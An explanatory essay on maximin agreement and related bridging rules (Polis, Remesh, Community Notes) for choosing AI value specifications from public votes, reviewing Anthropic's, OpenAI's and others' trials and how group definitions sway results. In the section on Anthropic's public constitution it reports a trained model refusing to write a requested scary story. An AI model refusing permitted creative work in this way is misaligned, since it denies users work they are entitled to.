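# Maximin agreement across groups as a rule for choosing AI values

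## What maximin agreement is and where it is used

Maximin agreement is a rule for ranking proposals when voters belong to groups that often disagree. The organiser of the vote works out what share of each group agrees with each proposal, then ranks the proposals by their lowest share. For example, a proposal with 65% support in both of two groups ranks above one with 95% support in one group and 30% in the other, because its lowest share is 65% rather than 30%. Since 2023, researchers have applied the rule to the question of how AI systems should behave.

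### Value specifications

A value specification is a document that sets out how an AI system should behave, and that developers use to train the system or judge its answers. Anthropic calls the document for its Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which hold until somebody asks for something else. For example, a user can generally get the model to insult him for fun, because his request outranks the policy against abuse, but he cannot get its help making a bomb.

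Anthropic began training Claude in 2023 with a technique called Constitutional AI. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers become training examples. In a further stage, a model compares two answers to the same request and picks the one that fits a principle better. Training then rewards answers like the ones it picked. Anthropic now has Claude use the whole constitution to produce training material, including answers that follow the document and rankings of possible answers. OpenAI uses several techniques to train its models to follow its Spec, and tests them on scenarios that cover the Spec's provisions. Both companies acknowledge that their models still depart from these documents.

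A developer can also learn directly from human ratings. Annotators choose the better of two answers, and training combines their choices into a single reward score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when annotators disagree about values, combining their choices this way settles the disagreement but hides how it was settled. In their view, a written constitution has the same problem, because choosing its principles is also a way of combining people's preferences. However, outsiders can read the principles that result.

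That visibility has drawn attention to who writes these documents. When Anthropic announced an experiment with public input in 2023, it conceded that developers have an "outsized role" in selecting values, since it had written the constitution itself. OpenAI said in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues more bluntly in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (2026) that the documents shaping how billions of people deal with AI are written by a few employees, who are unrepresentative of the United States and even less representative of users worldwide.

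*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that humanity should keep the power to choose its own future, and concludes that the most powerful AI systems should aim at the futures people want. Since people want different futures, this requires a function that combines what they want into one decision. The paper leaves open which function is right, and maximin agreement is one candidate.

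Frazier also records a rival view that many contested questions have no single correct set of values to vote on, and that developers should build models that can represent a range of reasonable positions. Public choice would still have a role, because somebody would have to decide which positions fall outside the range and what a model does when a user has expressed no preference.

### From votes to principles

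The organisers of a public process for writing a value specification first decide whose views should count. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the report on Anthropic's experiment, argues that organisers must define the relevant public explicitly, or they will end up treating one population's values as universal. They then recruit a sample that resembles that public. Anthropic sought about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Konya, Schirch and colleagues began each run of a similar process with 250 to 300 Americans (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023).

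A statement is a sentence about how an AI should behave, and participants usually write many of them. Konya and colleagues asked, for instance, how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus. One participant wanted it to offer reputable sources, and another wanted it to avoid the topic. In Anthropic's process, people could vote on rules already in the list or add their own.

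Participants then vote on one another's statements. On Polis, the open-source consultation platform that Anthropic used, they agree, disagree or pass. On Remesh, which Konya and colleagues used and where Konya works, they say whether they agree with single statements and choose one statement from each pair. Nobody can read several hundred statements carefully, so Remesh's software estimates the missing votes from the ones people cast.

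After the vote, the organisers need to divide participants into groups. They can use demographic segments, based on traits that participants declare, such as age, religion or party. Or they can have an algorithm look for opinion clusters, which are sets of people who vote alike whatever their background. Remesh reports results by demographic segment, while Polis uses opinion clusters.

The organisers then score every statement by maximin agreement. The highest-scoring statements go forward, and somebody words them as principles for a value specification. This wording step involves more discretion than the scoring might suggest. In Konya and colleagues' process, GPT-4 summarised the top responses, drafted policy clauses from them, and then estimated how well the closest matching response justified each clause. The facilitators chose among the clauses by hand. Experts revised the draft, a second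 sample of the public commented on it, and a third sample of about 1,000 people voted on the finished text. The researchers used the lowest support in any group to pick raw statements and then, after a good deal of editing by people and a language model, to report support for the final policy.

### The two scores

Take a statement s and a group G. The agreement rate, written a(s, G), is the share of the people in G who agree with s. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, rank statements by the lowest agreement rate:

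a_min(s) = the minimum of a(s, G) over all the chosen groups G

They call this max-min agreement, and the 2023 policy paper has "max-min bridging agreement" for the same thing. Polis uses another formula on the same rates. Its score, group-informed consensus, multiplies them:

group-informed consensus(s) = a(s, G₁) × a(s, G₂) × … × a(s, Gₖ)

Suppose that 90% of one group and 60% of the other agree with a statement. Its lowest agreement rate is 0.60, so at least 60% of each group agrees with it. Its group-informed consensus is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, which can be read as the probability that two people, one drawn at random from each group, both agree.

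The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that, before multiplying the rates, Polis adds 1 to each group's count of agreeing votes and 2 to its count of all votes, so that a group with no votes starts at one half. If each group in the example had cast only ten votes, the rates of 0.90 and 0.60 would become 10/12 and 7/12, and the product would fall from 0.54 to 0.49. With thousands of votes, the correction has almost no effect. A pass is not an agreement, so it lowers the rate wherever organisers count passes as votes.

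Neither formula includes group size, so fifty people in one group count as much as five thousand in another, provided that both rates are accurate. This was important to Konya and colleagues, who were looking for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They expected unequal numbers from the two sides, did not want to turn anyone away, and needed a process in which the larger side could not outvote the smaller.

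Real data are less clear-cut than the example. Among the vaccine responses in the 2023 policy process, two had the same overall support, 55%. One asked the AI to offer reputable sources. Across segments by age, sex and religiosity, agreement with it ranged from 49% among non-religious participants to 61% among religious participants. The other asked the AI to state only well-known facts from both sides, and its lowest rate was 51%, among people under 34. Maximin agreement across these segments therefore ranks the second response higher. But the two minimums differ by only two percentage points, in segments of about a hundred people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

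### Where the rule came from

Maximin agreement belongs to a family of methods called bridging, which rank items by approval from people who usually disagree with each other. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) contrasts bridging with the way social media feeds usually rank posts. A feed built to maximise clicks and replies can promote a post because it infuriates half its readers, whereas a bridging feed would promote posts that both sides like. The paper defines bridging more broadly, to include anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. Approval from several groups is an imperfect proxy for that aim, since two people can endorse the same sentence without trusting each other any more than before.

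In 2012, the Australian policy forum YourView became the first to use a bridging method. Polis arrived at the idea independently and became much better known, partly through consultations on digital policy in Taiwan. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that documents the method, presents group-informed consensus as a guard against the "tyranny of the majority". One small group united against a comment can keep the comment's score low even if every other group supports it unanimously.

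Community Notes, the feature on X that attaches readers' corrections to posts, does not sort voters into groups. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the feature's original title, describes an algorithm that places voters and notes in a continuous space of opinion. The algorithm predicts each vote from how readily the voter approves of notes in general, how much approval the note attracts in general, and how well the positions of voter and note match. Because the match accounts for the support a note gets from its own side, the note's general approval does not depend on side, and the algorithm ranks notes by this general approval.

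The use of minimum agreement on the Remesh platform grew out of diplomatic work. The United Nations has used Remesh for peacebuilding since 2020 and has run more than 60 collective dialogues on it, in which a moderator puts open questions to a large group and the participants vote on each other's answers. The platform already reported agreement for every demographic segment, so a rule that takes the lowest figure was easy to add. Konya and colleagues used this rule in 2023 under OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, naming the Polis score as an alternative, and wrote guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines and wars.

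The term "maximin" came to this setting through the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) Konya and colleagues cite. Rawls used it for the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is better than that of any other option, and he drew on this rule to defend social arrangements that do the most for the least advantaged.

### Public input at the leading developers in 2026

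Public votes do not decide what the leading value specifications contain. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors, several other people at Anthropic, "several Claude models" and many further contributors. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts during drafting and describes no public vote. It has since held conversations with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* it hopes that these "might inform" the constitution. Neither form of consultation includes a tally or a rule that binds the company to a result.

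The new constitution would also be harder to assemble from votes than Anthropic's earlier one, which was a list of standalone principles, similar to what a ranking of statements produces. The 2026 text explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways and how it should weigh one aim against another. Scoring statements one at a time can supply material for such a text, but little of the reasoning that connects them.

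Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final version. The public contributes through feedback forms, published criticism and research. In the largest recent exercise, which OpenAI reported in August 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and a reasoning model drafted amendments. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants never voted on a principle, and OpenAI did not go back to them with the final proposals.

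Google DeepMind has no single document of this kind. Frazier considers its policy guidelines for the Gemini app the nearest equivalent. He finds that at all three companies a small number of people, most of them employees, still make the decisions.

Anthropic's 2023 experiment went further than any of this, since it trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. It used the Polis score, under the name group-aware consensus. So far, maximin agreement has shaped trial guidelines but no leading developer's specification. If a developer let the public help draft its specification, it would need a rule for turning millions of conflicting votes into a short list of principles, and a simple majority would let large groups override small ones. Should it instead choose principles by their support in the group that agrees with them least?

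## Trials with the public and what they produced

In 2023, Konya and colleagues used maximin agreement for each of their three sets of guidelines for AI assistants. That same year, Anthropic trained a model on principles it had selected with the Polis score. In 2024, a third trial used maximin agreement with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Of the two largest public processes since then, one measured agreement across all participants together, and the organizers of the other have not named a formula.

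### Guidelines on medical advice, wars and vaccines

Each of the three runs took about two weeks and involved at least 1,500 Americans. Before the first vote, participants read an introduction to AI assistants and the issue, and discussed the issue in writing. In each run, they wrote about 5,000 answers and cast nearly 100,000 votes. The researchers contrast this with citizens' assemblies, where members of the public study an issue together. These assemblies can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The researchers' figure of about $10,000 per run covers only recruiting participants, not the facilitators, experts or software.

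The researchers used the lowest agreement rate near the start of the process. For each open question, they took the responses that scored best on it across segments by age, gender, religion, race and party, and GPT-4 drafted 30 to 40 clauses from them. To rank the clauses, the software multiplied the lowest agreement rate of the best supporting response by GPT-4's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly that response implied the clause. For example, a draft clause that the AI should link to reputable medical sources scored 0.48, because its supporting response had a lowest agreement rate of 0.6 and GPT-4's estimate was 0.8. The facilitators picked 7 to 15 clauses from the ranked list, but they could pass over a high-scoring clause to keep the set varied and coherent.

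The final votes on the three sets of guidelines came out as follows:

| Guidelines | Participants in the run | Recruitment cost | Overall support | Lowest support in any segment | Segment with the lowest support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% | Women, non-religious people, Black people, and people with at most a high school education (all 70%) |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% | Religious people who are not Christian |
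| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% | Republicans |

The researchers chose vaccines to test whether the process would work on a politically divisive topic. Support for the resulting text was 87% among Democrats, 76% among independents and 72% among Republicans. The 15-point gap between Democrats and Republicans was much wider than the six-point gap for medical advice. Every segment contained at least 100 people. In a sample of 100, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, which is more than the difference between overall support and the lowest support in any segment in each of the three runs.

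The clauses read more like advice to a new employee than technical rules. The vaccine guidelines include "In cases of contradiction between pharmaceutical company information and medical journals, prioritize medical journals," which had 77% support. A medical clause with 72% support begins "Do not diagnose fatal conditions or suggest a user may be dying" and makes an exception for emergencies in which the AI urges the user to call for help. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%.

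One of the least popular clauses came from experts. A draft of the medical guidelines mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them, and doctors who reviewed it suggested a hierarchy, with the guidelines of medical societies at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. The facilitators added a clause with this hierarchy, and 64% of the public supported it. The others may have disliked the ranking, or had no view on whether a meta-analysis should outrank a randomised trial. A nearly identical passage in the vaccine guidelines got 73% support. The hierarchy was not chosen by a maximin vote, although the researchers present the document containing it as common ground.

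The least popular vaccine clause, also at 64%, dealt with questions on which doctors themselves disagree. Konya and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem as their main limitation. A process that searches for consensus does not handle issues that have none, yet somebody must still decide what the AI does about them. For these issues, they suggest switching to a plain count of approvals or a more flexible formula. They also concede that a statement's score depends entirely on the segment that agrees with it least.

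The participants were also unrepresentative. They were less religious and more excited about AI than Americans in general, and 7% were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare every clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It found no conflicts, but the check was not very demanding, because GPT-4 classified between 73% and 87% of the pairs as unrelated.

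The larger problem is that voters never saw rival guidelines that the same team had built from, say, the responses with the highest overall support. The lowest support in any group, 70% to 75%, is a good result for a text on vaccines or war. But the guidelines went through several rounds of editing between the selection of responses and the final vote, and the editing may have contributed as much to that result as the rule did. The team also did not train a model on the guidelines. It refined the method for a 2024 study of language models, *Chain of Alignment*, and then used it in the Middle East.

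### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic ran its trial with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 each. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one of their own, which reduced repetition. A screening questionnaire limited the trial to people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it. In pilots without the screen, participants were confused and submitted statements that were off topic or made no sense. The screen also excluded the many Americans who had paid little attention to AI.

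The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements and cut them to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as that the AI keep up with current events. The organisers had supplied 21 example statements at the start, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They think these examples are unlikely to have affected the outcome, because only the earliest voters would have seen them more often than other people's proposals. However, at least nine of the 21 appear in the finished public constitution, alone or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine are among the seven inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants voted for these statements, but it is hard to know whether they would have proposed them on their own.

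Polis sorted the voters into two opinion clusters, which itself affected the result. The organisers then ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, the product of the two clusters' agreement rates. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and went down the list until they had the same number, partly to make the two documents comparable and partly because they did not know whether the training method would work with a much longer text. The last statement included scored 0.723.

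If both clusters agree equally with a statement, a score of 0.723 corresponds to about 85% agreement in each, because 0.85 × 0.85 is roughly 0.723. Unequal support could also be enough, since 95% in one cluster and 77% in the other gives 0.73. But the cut-off sets a minimum for each cluster, because a statement with less than 72.3% agreement in one would fail even if the other were unanimous. Participants agreed on most of what they proposed, so the median score was 0.70 and the cut-off fell only slightly above the middle of the list. The excluded statements included one putting the common good above individual rights and an opposing one putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

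Three people merged overlapping statements by hand, and the team reworded the results as instructions that begin "Choose the response that". The public constitution has 75 of these. It shares roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's, and the five borrowed examples must have contributed to that overlap. The public text puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's included warnings against appearing to give medical advice and a test of whether an answer would be suitable for children. The public version has no close match for either.

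Anthropic then trained two models of the size of Claude Instant, a small model of that period. It used the same data, settings and prompts for both, and changed only the constitution. For the helpfulness and harm scores, raters talked to two models at once and chose the reply they preferred, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use to compare strength:

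| Measure | Model with the public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmfulness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The first three differences are negligible. The fourth is just large enough to be statistically significant, and it favours the public model under the label in the study's results table. The study's text uses the label "harmlessness" for the same score, which would reverse the finding. The difference is small either way, since a gap of 22 Elo points means raters would prefer one model to the other about 53% of the time.

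The public model had a lower bias score in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of social bias. Its questions are about situations described with too little information to answer them, and the test checks whether the model relies on a stereotype instead.

The reductions were largest for disability and physical appearance. *Collective Constitutional AI* connects the reduction for disability with the public's principle on accessibility. The 2023 announcement of the trial, which has the same title, calls the overall difference clear but small.

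The researchers also gave both models questions from American opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of real respondents. The model with the public's constitution matched respondents less well than the other model, by two to three percentage points, for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. This is probably because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with participants' request for an impartial AI. The trial aimed to make a model follow rules the public chose, which is different from matching the public's opinions.

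The public model more readily took a position on questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why it was not, while the other model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. The public principles also had less desirable effects. One principle was "Choose the response that is least scary", though presumably few of the people who agreed with it were thinking of fiction. When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one.

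The researchers picked some of these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples show how the models can behave but not how often they behave that way. The trial did not directly test whether either model followed its constitution. Both models trained on the same set of prompts, some of which may have been unrelated to the public's principles, and Anthropic later said this was probably a mistake. Anthropic also doubted that the team could have completed the training without close help from the method's inventors, which matters for any plan to have outsiders run the process.

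### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya and colleagues used maximin agreement with Israelis and Palestinians. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, and published the results in 2025. They treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a separate group, alongside Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, because dividing people only into Israelis and Palestinians might have marginalised these citizens.

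Each side first held a separate dialogue, and about 100 people took part in this phase. They described what they would not accept from the other side and what they would not do themselves. For instance, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said they would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had already said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers shared such results with all sides to build trust before about 120 people met in a joint online dialogue.

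A statement went forward if its maximin agreement (the lowest agreement rate in any group) passed a threshold, or if it did well under the algorithm behind Community Notes. The researchers added the second route because they had many demographic segments and used software to estimate missing votes. Under maximin, one wrongly low estimate for a small segment can eliminate a statement. GPT-4 condensed the surviving statements, native speakers checked the wording, and representatives of the different sides reviewed it. All participants could then vote on every final statement, so the published figures involve no estimates.

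At least 90% of every side agreed with each of five joint demands to world leaders, including an immediate ceasefire with the release of all hostages and an international coalition to help rebuild Gaza. At least 84% of every side agreed with each of five messages to residents of the region. The message with the lowest agreement, 84%, called for an end to the occupation and to the expansion of settlements.

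Participants also ranked the statements, and the researchers gave each side equal weight in the combined ranking. The ceasefire demand ranked first but came only fourth of five by lowest agreement rate. The message about the occupation ranked second but had the lowest rate of the five, while recognition of both peoples' right to self-determination ranked fourth but had the highest. With 120 people in three equal groups, one person would move a group's figure by 2.5 points, so some of these gaps are tiny, but the difference between 84% and 96% is harder to dismiss. The lowest agreement rate measures how widely people accept a statement but is a poor measure of how much they care about it, so anyone who used it to choose statements for a short document could leave out what participants considered most urgent.

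The participants had chosen to work for peace, and the researchers warn against treating their views as those of Israelis or Palestinians in general. The researchers also published only part of the results, mainly points of common ground meant for the outside world, so readers can't tell how often the process failed to find any. The separate dialogues and the work on trust may explain the high figures just as well as the selection rule does. Still, the trial shows that people on opposing sides of a war can endorse the same specific demands.

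### Public processes since 2025

In its 2025 exercise on the Model Spec, OpenAI tested two ways of turning participants' rankings of answers into amendments, and used neither the minimum nor the product. In the automatic version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements between participants and the Spec, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the Spec's ranking of answers closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher drafted changes after reading participants' explanations, and a model judged whether the explanations supported each draft.

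Both versions pool all the participants, so an amendment could succeed even if it moved the Spec further from the views of one religion or country, as long as it moved the Spec closer to the views of enough other people. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. Participants' disagreements with the Spec clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Groups are likely to differ on these topics, so a breakdown by group would have been especially useful.

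In a follow-up, OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset that pairs value-sensitive prompts with criteria that participants wrote for judging the answers. It is meant to show which values lie behind people's different preferences. This could help with the disagreements that the first exercise set aside, although someone would still have to decide how to resolve them.

Anthropic's partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, continued to use the product rule in *Community Models*. A community proposes principles and votes on them in Polis, and the software keeps those with high group-informed consensus. The model uses the resulting constitution only after training. Each time a user asks a question, the model compares the question with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. Groups that can't afford to train a model can therefore use the method.

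Three of the communities were Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The former prisoners produced the principle that the AI should always suggest contacting a lawyer before a parole officer, since standard advice can put people on parole at risk. Outside experts might well have missed this. All three groups completed their constitutions, but their members then made little use of the chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project found that people tended to start with abstract values rather than concrete needs, and that individuals could usually get what they wanted by asking an ordinary chatbot. It concluded that collective rules are more useful where nobody can opt out, as when a school district introduces AI tutors or a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to treat first.

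*Global Dialogues* describes the Collective Intelligence Project's largest project, which runs sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh and puts the results into an open dataset for developers, governments and researchers. *Democracy and AI*, the organisation's review of its work in 2025, reports that six rounds that year involved more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. The review describes the method as "bridging-based and structured aggregation" but gives no formula. Much of the published output consists of ordinary survey percentages, such as the 58% of participants who agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local representatives. These percentages can inform a value specification, but they do not determine which principles belong in it.

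The same review covers a smaller process on political bias that more closely resembles the earlier trials. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped to produce 107 criteria for judging whether an AI's answers are politically neutral. The Collective Intelligence Project reports "over 70% consensus across political groups". This could mean that over 70% of each group agreed, which would be a maximin result, or that over 70% of all participants did, which could be true even if agreement in one group was much lower.

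### The comparison that is still missing

No published trial appears to have trained two models on principles selected from the same votes, one using maximin agreement and the other using a different rule. Anthropic came closest in its training, but its two models differed in who had written the principles, and it scored the public's statements with only one formula. The public model's lower bias is therefore not evidence for or against any way of combining votes. Konya and colleagues used maximin agreement but did not train a model, and in the peacebuilder dialogues they combined it with a second method.

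Part of the missing experiment would be cheap because Anthropic has released its votes. Anyone can rank the same 275 statements by their lowest agreement rate in any group and see which principles would change. Training a second model would hardly be worth the expense if the two lists were nearly identical, but if they differed, it would be the only way to find out whether the difference affects the model's behaviour.

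## How the choice of groups decides the result

Anyone re-ranking Anthropic's 275 statements by their lowest agreement rate across groups would have to choose which groups to compare. Different groupings of the same people can put different statements at the top, even if nobody changes a vote.

### One set of votes, three winners

Suppose that a process has equal numbers of young left-wing, young right-wing, old left-wing and old right-wing participants, and that they vote on three statements. The percentages who agree are as follows:

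| Statement | Young left | Young right | Old left | Old right | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| T | 80 | 80 | 45 | 45 | 62.5 |
| U | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The lowest agreement rate of each statement then depends on how the organiser groups the participants:

| Grouping | S | T | U | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By age | 70 | 45 | 60 | S |
| By politics | 50 | 62.5 | 60 | T |
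| By age and politics together | 50 | 45 | 60 | U |

Grouping by age selects S, because the left's enthusiasm and the right's doubts average out within each age group. Grouping by politics selects T, because the gap between young and old averages out within each political group. If the organiser separates all four combinations of age and politics, U wins because it is the only statement with the same support in every group, even though its overall support is the lowest of the three, ten points below S.

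All of these groupings are reasonable, so an organiser who had already seen the votes could decide the winner by choosing the groups, and still give a respectable reason for the grouping.

### Splitting a group can only lower the score

Suppose an organiser splits a group G of n people into subgroups G₁, …, Gₘ with n₁, …, nₘ members. Then:

a(s, G) = (n₁/n) × a(s, G₁) + … + (nₘ/n) × a(s, Gₘ)

When a group G is split into subgroups, its agreement rate a(s, G) is a weighted average of the subgroups' rates. A weighted average cannot be smaller than its smallest term, so at least one subgroup has a rate no higher than a(s, G). Splitting G therefore either lowers a_min(s) or leaves it unchanged.

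At one extreme, the organiser puts everybody in a single group. The lowest agreement rate is then the overall level of support, and the rule becomes an ordinary count of approvals. At the other extreme, every person is a group of one. Each rate is then either 0 or 1, so a statement scores 1 if everyone agrees with it and 0 otherwise. The organiser chooses a point between these extremes by deciding how finely to divide people.

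This makes scores from different processes hard to compare. A minimum of 70% across twenty segments is harder to reach than 70% across two. The same holds for the Polis score, because the product of two subgroups' rates is never larger than the smaller rate.

The result depends on how participants are divided as well as on the number of groups. If an organiser split them by the last digit of their phone numbers, the agreement rates would hardly change, except by chance. Splitting changes the ranking when the dividing line follows a real disagreement, so it matters which of the three methods in use an organiser chooses to find that line.

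### Declared segments

Demographic segments are the simplest groups to form. They exist before anyone votes, and outsiders can understand them without knowing statistics. They protect the kinds of people the organisers thought to ask about.

In the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, Konya and colleagues chose which traits to record by considering whether each trait was likely to divide people on the topic, whether they needed it to check how representative the participants were, and whether recording it would endanger anonymity. Only the first criterion concerns disagreement, and practical limits also affect the choice. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that Anthropic could not balance its sample by race because it depended on a survey company's demographic tools.

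A segment's overall support doesn't show disagreement within the segment. In the example above, 70% of young people agree with S, but this figure describes neither the young left nor the young right. Konya and colleagues avoided a more serious case of this by treating Palestinian citizens of Israel as a separate side. If these citizens had made up a fifth of a single Israeli group, a statement with 90% support among Israeli Jews and 20% among Palestinian citizens would have shown 76% support among "Israelis" and would probably have counted as common ground.

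### Opinion clusters

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Polis software finds groups in the votes themselves. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If a participant hasn't voted on a statement, it fills in the average vote for that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

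Principal component analysis then reduces the table to two dimensions. It finds the two directions in which participants differ most and uses them to place everyone on a map. People who cast few votes land near the centre because averages fill most of their row. To correct for this, Polis multiplies their distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the person voted on. For someone who voted on a quarter of the statements, the factor is 2.

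Finally, the k-means algorithm divides the map into k clusters. It assigns each person to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. Polis tries every k from two to five and scores each by how compact and well separated its clusters are. To keep the groups stable as votes arrive, it switches to a new k only after that k has scored best four times in a row.

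Clusters can protect a minority that no questionnaire would have identified, and they require no personal data. But they depend on many choices that participants never see. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and found that about three quarters of those with a recorded number of groups had exactly two. Two is the lowest number the software can choose, so it would still split a public with no real division into two camps.

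Each time Polis recalculates the groups, it starts from the previous result, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes came in. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone and got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations, usually a higher one. Gelauff does not argue that the recomputed groups are better, and could not reproduce the published groups from Polis's exported data. This is awkward for a rule whose result depends on the groups, and the Computational Democracy Project itself warns that group-informed consensus "can vary significantly" with the groups chosen.

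Grossi (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that principal component analysis was not made for agree-or-disagree votes. K-means can also leave some people far from the centre of their own cluster, so that they count towards the agreement rate of a group whose views they do not share. Grossi suggests borrowing from work on fair clustering, which looks for clusters that represent their members better.

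The map can also rest on sparse data. In Anthropic's trial, the average participant voted on about 38 statements, and 275 remained after moderation, so at least 86% of the entries in the table were averages rather than actual votes. The map also depends on which statements people vote on. In the median conversation that Gelauff studied, the organiser wrote 23 statements before voting opened. If many statements concern one controversy, the clusters will tend to follow it, even if another matters more for the final document.

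### A continuous axis

Community Notes does without groups. Its model, which *Birdwatch* introduced in 2022, predicts the rating that user u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more generous this user is than others. f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on an axis of disagreement. Their product is positive when user and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. i_n is the note's general appeal after accounting for the other terms, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note. The model estimates all the terms together by finding values that predict the known ratings well, without any prior definition of what the axis means.

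The model also penalizes large values, and the penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the one on f_n. Suppose μ is 0.5, all users are equally generous, and each user sits at either +1 or −1 on the axis. If many users on both sides call a note helpful, only a high i_n can explain the ratings, and the note scores close to 0.5. If one side calls it helpful and the other unhelpful, f_n explains all the ratings and the note scores 0. If only users at +1 have rated the note, and all of them found it helpful, i_n and f_n could explain the ratings equally well. The heavier penalty on i_n then assigns five sixths of the effect to f_n, and the note scores about 0.08. The threshold for showing a note in 2022 was 0.40, so approval from one side was not enough, however many users on that side gave it.

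Organisers can rank statements for a value specification by replacing "helpful" with "agree", as Konya and colleagues did in their second method for selecting statements. They then don't have to define the groups, but no group is guaranteed a minimum level of agreement. A small group whose objections are unrelated to the main axis of disagreement can reject a statement unanimously and barely affect its score.

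After a first round of scoring, the 2022 version also dropped anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This test and a similar one for people who wrote notes removed roughly half of the raters. The aim was to exclude careless and malicious people, but a sincere minority that often disagreed with both main camps could also have failed the rating test.

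A single axis may also be too few. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to 213 million ratings and allowed a second axis. One axis corresponded to left and right. They interpret the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, and including it improved the model's predictions of ratings not used to fit it. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the trust axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral on it.

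The two-axis model gives the divisive notes the same low score for general appeal, and some of them may just be less helpful, so the single axis did not necessarily keep good notes hidden. But the one-axis model can't distinguish a note that people who trust institutions like and others reject from one that leaves everybody lukewarm. Losing that distinction could matter for AI principles, since whether a chatbot should defer to official sources is the sort of question on which trust in institutions would divide people.

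Adding axes requires a lot of data. When Community Notes had only a few thousand raters, a second axis reduced prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073, and its developers decided the gain was not worth the risk of fitting noise. A public process with a thousand participants is closer to that situation than to Community Notes on X today.

### Do demographic traits predict views about AI?

If people of different ages, parties and religions want much the same from AI, grouping them by demographics will reveal few of their disagreements. Most of the recent evidence suggests that they do want much the same, though politics is an important exception.

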